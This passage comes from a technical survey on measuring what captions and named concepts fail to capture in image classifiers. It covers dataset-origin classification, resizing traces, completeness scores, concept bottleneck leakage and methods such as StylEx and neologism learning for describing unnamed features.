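Some of those patterns may be faint outlines. In a further experiment, people tended to find perturbations made with transformers more convincing than those made with convolutional networks, and the transformers' perturbations contained more edges. The correlation between edges and individual choices was weak, at 0.16, so outlines can explain only part of the effect. People were responding to something in the pictures, but they were asked only to choose, not to describe what it was.

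## Estimating how much reliance captions miss

One way to estimate what captions leave out of ordinary pictures is to train one classifier on the pictures and another on their captions, then compare the two. The comparison is nearly useless for everyday classes, because the caption of a horse picture almost always contains the word "horse", so it should use a label that isn't stated outright in the captions.

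### Which collection did the picture come from?

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, revived a task of this kind from 2011. A network sees one picture and guesses which of three web collections it came from: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC or DataComp (both drawn from web pages in general). Their network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Liu and He also split YFCC at random into three parts. Networks could memorise which part each training picture belonged to, but did no better than chance on new pictures. The real collections must therefore differ in some general way.

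Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tried to find out how. They altered all the pictures so as to keep only one kind of information, then trained a new network on the result. For captions, they had a vision-language model, LLaVA 1.5, describe each picture in a sentence and again in a paragraph, and trained a text model to guess the collection from the words alone. Their training was shorter than Liu and He's, so their accuracy on unaltered pictures was a little lower, at 82.0%. The last column below is the accuracy above guessing, as a percentage of what the original pictures allow:

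| What the classifier receives | Accuracy | Above-chance accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 82.0% | 100% |
| High frequencies only, in grey | 79.2% | 94% |
| Picture rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% | 91% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% | 82% |
| Low frequencies only, in grey | 70.4% | 76% |
| Map of objects and surfaces, in 150 categories | 69.8% | 75% |
| Paragraph-long caption | 66.1% | 67% |
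| One-sentence caption | 63.8% | 63% |
| New picture generated from the short caption | 58.1% | 51% |
| Average colour | 48.5% | 31% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the collections differ mostly in content and object shape. A language model's summary of sampled captions listed outdoor scenes and groups of people for YFCC, and single products on plain backgrounds for DataComp. They also rebuilt the pictures with an autoencoder because this should remove compression damage and similar traces, and accuracy fell by less than five points.

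However, an autoencoder doesn't remove every such trace. A tiny picture enlarged to fit the network's input is blurry, and the rebuilt version is presumably blurry too.

### Traces of resizing

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that the networks mainly detect traces of resizing. The three collections differ in the original size of their images. Many DataComp images are only about 100 pixels across, while CC is the most common source of images around 640 pixels across. Software resizes them all to 224 by 224, as it does the photographs and generated images in GenImage, and this leaves traces that indicate the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to tell the collections apart, with accuracies between 84% and 87%, and ran several experiments on them.

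In the most convincing one, they showed the trained networks 1,000 computer-generated textures that depict nothing. When the textures were 100 by 100 pixels, the networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 by 640, they assigned 23% to 26% to DataComp and about half to CC. The size of a picture can therefore change these networks' answers. But a texture contains little else for the networks to use, and the content of a real street scene might outweigh its size. Saving the same Flickr photographs at both sizes would test this.

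They also added a step to the resizing, shrinking every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarging it to 224 by 224, which should make the traces of resizing more alike. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. But the extra step also discards three quarters of the pixels, and with them small objects, lettering and fine texture, so we can't attribute the whole drop to reliance on traces of resizing.

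Liu and He had earlier run a harsher test, reducing all the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, which is smaller than even the typical small DataComp picture. Accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.4%, and at 32 by 32 it was still 68.4%. Few pictures need enlarging at these sizes, so most of the evidence about their original size should be gone. The two studies' results may differ because Liu and He trained on a million pictures per collection and Saleknia and Sabokrou on 10,000. Resizing traces may be the easiest thing to learn from a small sample.

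In a third experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou isolated what resizing removes. They shrank each picture to 224 by 224, enlarged it back to its original size, and subtracted one version from the other. Networks trained only on these differences identified the correct collection 88% to 89% of the time, more often than networks trained on the pictures themselves. But the differences consist largely of fine detail that shrinking destroys, so they still show the outlines of objects. Their strength also depends directly on the original size, since a picture that starts at 224 by 224 leaves no difference. The result shows that original size predicts the collection very well, at least in combination with outlines. It provides little evidence about networks trained in the usual way, because their input has already lost most of that detail.

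### What clustering discards

To measure content without such traces, Saleknia and Sabokrou took embeddings from DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, compressed each to 20 numbers, and grouped them into three clusters without using the labels. With the best matching of clusters to collections, only 47.0% of the pictures fell in the right cluster. A linear probe trained with labels on DINOv2 embeddings reached 66.9% accuracy. Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute the probe's advantage to low-level traces and conclude that the collections differ much less in content than earlier work suggested.

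In a good control for this, they used software to sharpen and enlarge the DataComp pictures, then tried to tell the new versions from the originals. A linear probe was right 76.6% of the time and clustering 50.0%, the same as guessing. So the embeddings contain traces of resolution, but clustering didn't detect them.

Clustering can just as easily miss a difference in content. Suppose every picture in one collection has a cat and every picture in another has a dog. Half of each collection was taken indoors and half outdoors. An algorithm that looks for two clusters may well separate indoor pictures from outdoor ones, because that difference is larger. It would then score 50%, even though a caption naming the animal would always identify the collection.

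The captions suggest that something like this happened. A text model trained on the captions, which contain no pixels, reached 66.1% accuracy. That is 33 points above chance, compared with 14 points for clustering. A captioner may write vaguer captions for small, blurry pictures, and a text model could learn from that. But Zeng and colleagues also trained a simple model only on which objects an image-recognition program had found in each picture, and it scored about 52%. GPT-4o scored 52.9% after seeing 360 example captions.

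Each study is therefore right about the cue it favours but too quick to dismiss the other. The pictures' content is enough to reach about two thirds, and resizing traces affect the answers of at least some networks. Neither study measured how much a network uses each cue on real photographs when both are available.

### Why the percentages add up to more than 100

For long captions, the share of above-chance accuracy is

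$$\frac{66.1 - 33.3}{82.0 - 33.3} = \frac{32.8}{48.7} \approx 67\%,$$

and for high frequencies it is 45.9/48.7, or about 94%. It is tempting to conclude that captions account for 67% of what the network knows and miss the other 33%. But then high frequencies would account for 94%, and the two shares would add up to 161%.

The problem is clearest with the filters. Zeng and colleagues split each grey picture's frequencies at the same point, so the high- and low-frequency versions have no frequencies in common and together make up the whole picture. Their shares still add up to 170%. Much of the information is redundant, as in the experiment on non-robust features, so each version gets full credit for what both contain.

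Zeng and colleagues also gave networks two altered versions of each picture at once:

| First version | Second version | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled boxes around objects, 61.5% | Outlines, 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Labelled boxes around objects, 61.5% | Shuffled pixels, 52.2% | 68.9% |
| Shuffled pixels, 52.2% | Outlines, 73.1% | 74.2% |

Shuffling the pixels leaves only their colours. The network scores 28 points above guessing when given only the labelled boxes, but adding the boxes doesn't improve its score if it already has the outlines. Either 28 or zero could therefore be taken as the contribution of the boxes, depending only on whether the boxes or the outlines are counted first.

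Some of the 33% that captions fail to recover is visible to people. The outlines alone recover more than the captions do, and most captions don't describe the exact shape and position of every object. A longer caption could mention some of these details. Lengthening the captions from a sentence to a paragraph raised accuracy by 2.3 points, and newer captioners than LLaVA 1.5 would probably raise it further.

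The quantity $I(Y; X \mid C)$ measures the information about the label that a picture adds once its caption is known, so it excludes what the caption already provides. One could estimate it by training one classifier on captions alone and another on captions and pictures together, then comparing their average losses. Zeng and colleagues combined altered pictures with one another but not with captions, and the accuracies alone are not enough to calculate this quantity. Even a perfect estimate would describe the collections, not what any particular network uses.

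### Two features that always agree

To see why, suppose a dataset has two equally common classes. Each picture has either a white or a dark background, which captions always mention, and either high or low JPEG quality, which captions never mention. Every picture with a white background has high quality, and every picture with a dark background has low quality. Either feature predicts the class correctly 90% of the time.

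Now take two models, one of which uses only the background and the other only the compression:

| Measurement | Model that uses the background | Model that uses compression |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained on captions | 90% | 90% |
| How often the caption classifier gives the model's answer | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a new model, after saving all pictures at one quality | 90% | 90% |
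| Answers that change when only the background changes | 100% | 0% |
| Answers that change when only the compression changes | 0% | 100% |

Captions miss everything the second model relies on, but the caption classifier recovers all of the above-chance accuracy in both cases, so anyone who based a report on it would conclude that captions miss nothing. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two models' answers match on every one. The models differ only in the last two rows, which require editing the pictures.

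Features in real data rarely agree perfectly, so the few pictures in which they disagree provide some evidence without any editing. Bias-to-Text depends on such pictures. But the more closely the features agree, the fewer of these pictures there are. Close agreement also makes it easier for a model to rely on the wrong feature, because doing so hardly affects its accuracy.

### Sufficiency, necessity and intervention

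The rows of that table show three measurements that are easy to confuse. To measure sufficiency, experimenters train a new model on the feature alone. High accuracy means the feature predicts the label, but other models may ignore it. To measure necessity, they remove the feature from the training and test pictures and train a new model on what remains. If accuracy holds up, something else in the pictures can replace the feature, although the original model may still have depended on it. The third measurement, an intervention, is the only one that measures reliance directly. Experimenters leave the trained model unchanged, change the feature in its input and record how its output changes.

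The main results on hidden features fit into this scheme as follows:

| Result | Measurement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A text model guesses the collection from captions | Sufficiency | Whether image classifiers use the same content |
| Networks trained on perturbed, relabelled pictures recognise real objects | Sufficiency | How much an ordinary network uses non-robust features |
| Networks predict race from heavily filtered X-rays | Sufficiency | Whether diagnostic models use race |
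| Probes read compression and camera make from embeddings | Sufficiency, but for identifying the trace itself | Whether the trace affects any classification |
| Trained networks still recognise some classes from 5% of the frequencies | Sufficiency for an existing model | Whether they need those frequencies in a complete picture |
| An adversarially trained network still gets 90.8% on CIFAR-10 | Necessity, roughly | What ordinary training produces |
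| New networks do better on textures without the lowest frequencies | Necessity | Whether those frequencies were spurious |
| A source tag turns a car into a "horse" | Intervention | How often the tag decides the answer in practice |
| Compressing real photographs makes a detector accept more of them | Intervention | Which pixels the detector responds to |
| Small perturbations reduce a network's accuracy to zero | Intervention | The effect of typical changes, as opposed to the worst ones |

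The adversarial training row is only a rough test of necessity because adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features but leaves them in the pictures.

Much of the evidence that seems most striking concerns sufficiency. There are fewer interventions, and they all either change something the experimenters had already identified or, in attacks, search for the most damaging change.

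To estimate a model's total reliance on what captions omit, one would need to make a typical change to everything they omit. One could pair each picture with another that has the same caption and count how often the trained model's answer differs between them. Such pairs would be easy to find if the captions were short, but the pictures would then also differ in much that a longer caption would mention. An image generator can produce pairs on demand. Zeng and colleagues generated a new picture from each short caption, but they trained a new network on the results, so their 58.1% is another measure of sufficiency. Showing these pictures to the network trained on the originals would be an intervention. However, the generator leaves its own traces in the pictures, and some answers would change because of those.

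### Completeness scores

Researchers have measured the gap between words and models more often with lists of concepts than with captions. A concept here is a property such as "stripes", to which a program gives each picture a score. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score for such lists:

$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

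The denominator contains the trained model's accuracy and the accuracy of guessing. To get $A_{\text{concepts}}$, Yeh and colleagues replace the output of one of the model's later layers with the picture's concept scores. A small extra network converts these scores into the form that the remaining layers expect. $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy that the model can then reach.

This ratio is calculated in the same way as the 67% for captions, except that part of the trained model stays in place. That makes it somewhat closer to an intervention, but redundancy is still a problem. If the scores for "white background" always agree with the traces of compression, the extra network can predict the traces from the scores, and the ratio will be 1 even if the model relies on compression.

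Conversely, a low completeness score may mean that the list of concepts lacks only one feature. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model outputs "yes" whenever an odd number of independent concepts is present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can predict the output no better than chance, so the score is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show how many features are missing.

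Rare shortcuts barely affect the score. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) works out the main part of the score for one yes-or-no concept $c$ and a model $h$ that answers +1 or −1:

$$S = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\,\big| \cdot \Pr(c(x) = \ell)$$

$S$ is how often one could correctly guess the model's answer from the concept alone. Suppose a tenth of the pictures carry a source tag, and the model answers "horse" for all of them and for 40% of the rest. Knowing whether a picture has the tag lets us guess the model's answer correctly 64% of the time, compared with 54% if we always guess "not a horse". The tag improves our accuracy by only ten points, even though it determines the answer wherever it appears.

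Yeh and colleagues' method finds directions in a network's activations that represent concepts, and scores how complete the set is. They note that a high score doesn't guarantee that people can understand the concepts. If a complete set makes no sense to people, the network may be using something that is hard to explain. An estimate of what words miss should therefore count only the concepts with adequate names as captured by words.

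### A remainder for what the concepts miss

Concept bottleneck models make predictions from concept scores alone, so that a person can read off the reasons. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to build one from an existing network and how to add back what the concepts leave out:

1. For each concept, find a direction in the network's embeddings. It can come from example pictures with and without the concept, or from CLIP's embedding of the concept's name.
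2. Score each picture by how far its embedding extends in each direction.
3. Train a simple linear classifier $g$ to predict the label from the scores.
4. Freeze $g$ and train a second linear classifier $r$ on the full embedding to correct its errors. The final prediction comes from the sum $g + r$.

The second classifier is called the residual. If the named concepts were enough, it would have nothing to add. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes:

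| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.8% | 70.1% |
| Concepts from example pictures | 77.7% | 52.0% |
| The same concepts and a residual | 87.1% | 68.0% |
| Concepts from names, through CLIP | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| The same concepts and a residual | 87.4% | 69.1% |

On CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues recovered 74% of the above-chance accuracy with their first list of concepts and 85% with their second. Changing the list shrank the unexplained part from 26% to 15%, with the same original model and images. Such a gap depends on the list and how it is scored, so it doesn't show that the remainder lacks a description.

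The order of training also matters. Because $g$ is trained first, everything the concepts share with unnamed features counts toward the concepts' contribution. If the residual were trained first, it could use the whole embedding, and the concepts would add almost nothing. The residual's contribution is therefore closer to a minimum for what the concepts miss than to an estimate of it.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a trained model of this type uses its unnamed part, which they call a sidechannel. They replace the sidechannel's value with one that doesn't depend on the picture, such as its average over the training data, and count how often the answer stays the same. The result is the Sidechannel Independence Score. This is an intervention, and an easy one, because the unnamed information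 already has its own place in the model. With 1,000 test pictures, their formula gives a margin of error of about 4 points. (Their worked example says 2.)

They found that leading models of this type depend heavily on their sidechannels when trained only for accuracy, and that a penalty during training reduces the dependence. But a model may use its sidechannel even if the concepts contain enough information to answer correctly. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two named concepts is present. A linear classifier can't express this rule, so the model has to rely on the sidechannel to answer correctly. A low score then reflects a limit of the classifier, not a missing name.

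Later work on these models is more explicit about missing concepts. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts a list as incomplete when the label is still uncertain once all its concepts are known, or $H(Y \mid C) > 0$. Random label errors, which no picture could explain, would also meet this condition. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses the better test of whether $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is close to zero, with concept labels in place of captions. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes experiments on specially constructed datasets with incomplete concept lists, which are useful for calibrating a residual because the experimenters know what is missing.

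Another approach starts from the embedding. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) first extracts concepts from what the network has learned, then uses a multimodal language model to name them. This method can list a feature before anyone has a word for it, although the name it is given may not fit.

### Named concepts that carry unnamed information

All these measurements assume that the score for "stripes" contains information only about stripes. A concept's score leaks information about the task if it reveals more about the label than the true presence or absence of the concept does. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats such leakage as a general weakness of the approach.

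In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built models with concept lists of random letter strings or terms from an article on Roman law. These models recognised more than 85% of the pictures in a 100-class version of ImageNet. Many recent models compute concept scores as weighted sums of the embedding, then compute the label from weighted sums of those scores. Together, the two steps are equivalent to one weighted sum of the embedding, so the choice of concepts need not matter.

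A tiny example shows how the information gets through. Suppose that embeddings consist of two numbers, $z_1$ for the animal's shape and $z_2$ for JPEG compression, and that the two "concept scores" are

$$s_1 = 3z_1 + z_2, \qquad s_2 = z_1 - z_2.$$

Even if we call the scores "fifth" and "jurisprudence", a classifier can recover compression exactly, as $z_2 = (s_1 - 3s_2)/4$. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove more generally that if the embeddings vary in only $m$ directions, $m$ random scores are normally enough to reconstruct them, even when each embedding contains far more than $m$ numbers. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, lists of real concepts did only slightly better than equally long lists of random ones.

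They also measured how wrong the named concepts can be without affecting accuracy. They used artificial pictures of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture, so the correct rule for turning concepts into labels was known as well. The first column of figures is the accuracy of a classifier that learned its own rule from the concept scores, and the second is the accuracy of the correct rule applied to the same scores:

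| Source of the concept scores | Learned rule | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Example pictures like those in the test | 100% | 100% |
| Example pictures of abstract patterns | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 100% | 4% |

Guessing among the 36 classes would give about 3% accuracy. In the last row, the concept scores were right 85% of the time on average, but each label depends on several concepts at once, and the correct rule applied to those scores did barely better than guessing. The learned rule's accuracy would not have revealed this problem, and a completeness score based on it would still be perfect. This case is extreme because Grounding DINO was trained on photographs, while these images show geometric shapes on a white background.

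Leakage makes the unexplained part look smaller than it is. The embeddings of many vision-language models contain traces of compression, so a list of concepts that never mentions compression may still pass information about it to the classifier. A completeness score near 1 could then hide the kind of feature an audit should find.

Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage because concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, and a model that strictly excludes everything else loses accuracy. The proposal is to train models to also perform well when an expert supplies the correct value of every concept, which encourages them to use the extra information without overriding the expert. That seems reasonable if the goal is an accurate model that accepts corrections, but even harmless leakage leads to a wrong estimate of how much the concept names leave out.

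Captions leave less room for leakage than concept scores do, because a word can't express a value to several decimal places. Converting each score to yes or no has a similar effect. Tapli and colleagues instead added a non-linear step to the score calculation, so that the two weighted sums no longer reduce to one. With this change, using irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points on the 100-class dataset. But accuracy was still roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so the scores evidently still carried a good deal of information that the concepts didn't name.

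An irrelevant list can also serve as a control. If a set of named concepts explains 85% of a model's accuracy, researchers could repeat the measurement with an equally long list of terms from Roman law. If that list explains 80%, the choice of concepts accounts for little of the 85%.

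## Giving a description to a feature that has none

Even if we could measure perfectly what captions miss, we still wouldn't know whether something else could describe it. The phrase "saved at quality 75" is a description only because engineers wrote software with a quality setting. Other features may lack a description because nobody has yet built an instrument or coined a word for them.

### Operations instead of words

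A recipe for changing a picture can serve as a description, since a reader who has only the recipe can apply it and see what happens. Take the classifier that learned to tell ants from bees by compression, with the ants saved at JPEG quality 75 and the bees at 95. An auditor chooses an operation $T$, such as saving at quality 75, applies it to $n$ pictures of bees, and averages the change in the probability that the classifier gives to "ant":

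$$\Delta_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,p(\text{ant} \mid T(x_i)) - p(\text{ant} \mid x_i)\,\big]$$

Counting changed answers is easier to read. A finding might look like this, with invented figures for pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly:

| Pictures | Operation | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bees | Save again at quality 95 | 1% |
| 1,000 bees | Save at quality 75 | 41% |
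| 1,000 bees | Blur, altering the pixels by the same average amount | 6% |
| 1,000 ants | Save again at quality 95 | 1% |
| 1,000 ants | Save the museum's uncompressed originals at quality 95 | 38% |

Saving a file at a higher quality, as in the fourth row, doesn't restore the detail it has already lost, so an auditor who tried only this operation would wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on the spurious feature. The blur, which is a control, changes far fewer answers than compression does, so a general loss of sharpness can't be the main explanation.

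The finding then fits in one sentence: "Saving a bee picture at JPEG quality 75 makes this classifier label it 'ant' 41% of the time." An engineer can act on it by saving all the uncompressed originals at one quality, retraining the classifier and repeating the test. If only the compressed files remain, the next best option is to save them all at quality 75, though the bee pictures may still contain traces of their first compression.

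An auditor doesn't have to suspect compression in advance, because a program could apply a standard set of operations (several JPEG settings, several filters, resizing to half size and back) to every class and list the operations that push answers towards a particular label. This would turn up legitimate features too, since blurring also removes the detail in a cat's fur, so the auditor would still have to decide which ones are spurious. Some traces can't be reproduced by a simple operation. For example, no command turns a phone's photograph into one from an older camera, so Ramos and colleagues had to photograph 730 scenes twice.

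### Features written as short programs

A few lines of code can also define a feature. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, did this for text classifiers, including two that read a pair of sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Their method has four main steps:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "never" in the second sentence.
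2. Software runs every line on 5,000 examples. It keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in the rest.
3. A language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The line of code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks the meaning.
4. The researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

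Ten patterns remained after the second step. The classifier built on BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of them, and the one built on its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Neither used the combination of a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second as a shortcut, although this spurious feature multiplied the odds of a contradiction in the dataset by about ten.

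The code can express more than a list of suspicious words can. In a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, most of the patterns Ravuru and Srivastava found were structural, such as length thresholds and counts of list items.

They also ran the method on film reviews, where it found words that predicted the label but none that the classifier relied on. They take this as the right result, because words of praise are what a sentiment label measures. But the test may be weaker evidence than they suggest, because a rewrite has to keep the review positive and so presumably swaps one word of praise for another. Even if the classifier depended heavily on praise in general, its output would hardly change.

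The method's main limit is that it can't find shortcuts that nobody can write as a true-or-false test in code. Ravuru and Srivastava give topic and style as examples. In one subset of the preference data, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. They say the subset might contain no surface patterns, or only patterns that such code can't express. Rewriting a sentence also changes more than the pattern. The method often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper bound for each.

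Images could suit this approach rather well. A program for detecting JPEG damage might compute

$$B(x) = \frac{\text{average brightness step across the edges of 8-by-8 blocks}}{\text{average brightness step between other neighbouring pixels}}$$

and return true if $B$ is clearly above 1. A language model that has read about JPEG could write this without being able to see the damage, so the weak link between the encoder and the caption wouldn't matter. The edit is also cleaner than in text, because saving a picture again leaves the scene as it was. But this particular program would have to run on the original file, since resizing moves the edges of the blocks.

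### Pairs of pictures that differ in one feature

A person or model still has to come up with the program. StylEx instead finds a feature first, then shows it to people, who describe it in their own words.

In *Explaining in Style* (2021), Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues use StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic pictures from a long list of "style" numbers, many of which control a single visible property. They train the generator together with an encoder so that it can rebuild any given photograph. The training also penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and rebuilt pictures, which discourages the generator from dropping details that the classifier uses. A search program then raises and lowers each style number in many pictures and keeps the numbers that change the classifier's output most.

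To see how much the penalty mattered, the researchers also trained StylEx without the classifier. The table shows how often changing up to ten style numbers was enough to flip the classifier's answer:

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a face | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
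| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Eye disease, from photographs of the retina | 0.0% | 100% |

Without the penalty, the generator drew only healthy retinas. A generator that aims only at realism can evidently leave out small details, as a captioner can, and the classifier's own reactions can put them back. (Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten numbers were rarely enough, but 40 flipped 94% of the answers.)

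After watching two animations of one of these features, people picked out another animation of the same feature 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other participants described each change in one to four words. For all but one feature, the descriptions all shared a word, such as "glasses" for a feature that affected the perceived age of a face. This is good evidence that people see the same thing, but Lang and colleagues didn't test whether somebody new could find the feature from the words.

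*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, the source of the partial descriptions of how networks predict race, applied StylEx to eight classifiers of medical images. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists looked at the pairs, named what changed, and proposed reasons for it. Several features were a surprise:

- **Eyeliner.** A classifier that detects low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye gave higher probabilities when the eyeliner was thicker. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the same feature raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. The panel suspected a shortcut.
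- **Exposure.** A change in the exposure of a chest X-ray made the classifier more likely to call it abnormal. Portable machines at the bedside give more variable exposures, and the patients they are used on tend to be sicker.
- **A ring around the cornea.** This ring usually comes with age, and so does poor control of blood sugar, yet the classifier treated a thicker ring as evidence of good control. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suggested that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy.

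Each pair is an intervention, so it shows that the classifier's output depends on the change. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* makes clear that the reasons for this dependence are only hypotheses. But a hypothesis about eyeliner is easy to test, and nobody had to list eyeliner as a candidate feature before the search began.

For some features, the animations made the change visible, but the experts on that panel still couldn't describe it clearly or explain it. StylEx also needs a generator that can draw the images well, which limits it mostly to standardised images such as X-rays and portraits.

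The two pictures in a pair might also look identical. The training penalty requires the classifier to react to the rebuilt picture as it did to the original, and a generator might achieve this with a pattern too faint for people to see. Lang and colleagues reject adversarial examples as explanations for this reason. An auditor could subtract one picture from the other and amplify the difference, but someone would still have to interpret the result.

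### Coining a word

If experts can see a change but have no word for it, they could invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that researchers should coin words for the machines' concepts instead of using existing ones. A familiar label can lead people to assume that the machine's concept is the same as their own. One of their examples is a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, which overlaps with what people mean by sentiment but probably differs from it in ways nobody has worked out.

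They accept that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, though it might be very long, but they object that using such descriptions is inconvenient. Without the word "house", people could still describe houses, but they would have to do so every time, and they could never form "houseboat". So their argument supports a length limit on descriptions more than the idea that some features cannot be described in words.

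Hewitt and colleagues point out that a label alone doesn't help anyone recognise the feature. A learner must also be able to grasp the concept. They cite work in which researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all world champions in some form of the game. Hewitt and colleagues expect people to remain unable to reason about some things, including adversarial examples.

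In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can learn a new word and then explain it. They added one word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, and trained only that word's embedding, keeping the rest of the model frozen. Each of the 2,100 training examples paired a request for "a ___ answer" with a certain kind of reply. They then asked the model what the word meant, had a stronger model condense its replies into a description, and replaced the word in the request with this description.

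The table shows how far each version moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%):

| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Very long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
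| Average of all seven kinds tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions lost little on average. The worst result was for the habit of using the word "like", which "uses the word 'like' a lot" would describe perfectly. The model learned the habit but couldn't report it. This was a failure of the describer, since the language had all the words it needed. Captioners and compression may often fail in a similar way.

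Some of the single synonyms were odd, such as "lack", which the model offered for one-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average, and the same request cut the median reply of another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Because of them, testing descriptions with a language model as the reader, as Gu and colleagues did, is risky: the model might pass a description that would mean nothing to a person.

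In these experiments, the researchers chose kinds of text they could already name. Training a word for an unnamed feature of images would require examples with and without the feature, so someone would have to find the feature first. The word could still be useful afterwards. Shahgir and colleagues got better results from a vision-language model after teaching it made-up names for squiggles, and a captioner might likewise learn a word for the difference between quality 75 and quality 95.

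### A name that came from study

The coined name "high-low frequency detector" has worked. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) were cataloguing the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, when they found 15 neurons of a kind they hadn't expected. Each one responds when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other is smooth.

The researchers reached the name through several kinds of evidence. They generated pictures that excited each neuron as strongly as possible, and collected the photographs that did so naturally, which often showed a sharply focused object, such as a hummingbird's head, against a blurred background. The neurons also responded where no object ended, for instance to the text of a watermark, which counted against "boundary detector", a reasonable guess from the earlier images. The researchers then made artificial patterns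 with different frequencies on the two sides, rotated them, and found that each neuron responded mainly to a limited range of directions. Finally, they traced the connections and found that each detector combines one group of earlier neurons that respond to high frequencies with another group that respond to low ones.

The name lets a reader predict what will excite such a neuron, even in untested pictures. It also applies to other systems. Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in three other networks, all about a third of the way through. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) later found neurons in mice that prefer a fine texture in one part of their field of view and a fixed, coarser pattern in the other. They used the name from artificial networks to explain what their neurons resembled.

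A feature that surprised specialists can now be described in four familiar words. But this was a favourable case, because people can see the feature once it is pointed out, individual neurons respond to it, and it recurs across networks. The useful but brittle sum that Goh built from photographs of trucks and frogs has none of these advantages, except perhaps the last. The work also took a research team considerable effort for just one family of neurons, and the team wasn't looking for shortcut features.

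### Training for features that people can recognise

The remaining option is to change the model, because the features that an adversarially trained network uses are usually easier for people to recognise.

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) use an adversarially trained network to search for shortcuts in ImageNet. For each of the 1,000 classes, they select the five neurons in the network's last layer before the decision that contribute most to the class's score. People then look at the five pictures of the class that excite each neuron most, along with heatmaps and versions of the pictures that a program has altered to excite the neuron even more. The method depends on adversarial training because it makes these alterations exaggerate something visible, such as petals, whereas in an ordinary network they tend to look like noise.

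The viewers decide whether the neuron responds to part of the object or to something spurious. For example, a neuron that responds to flowers counts as legitimate for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies. The viewers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs spurious, spread over 357 classes.

After that, the method needs no words at all. Wang and colleagues score each picture $x$ of a class $c$ by how strongly the spurious neurons respond to it:

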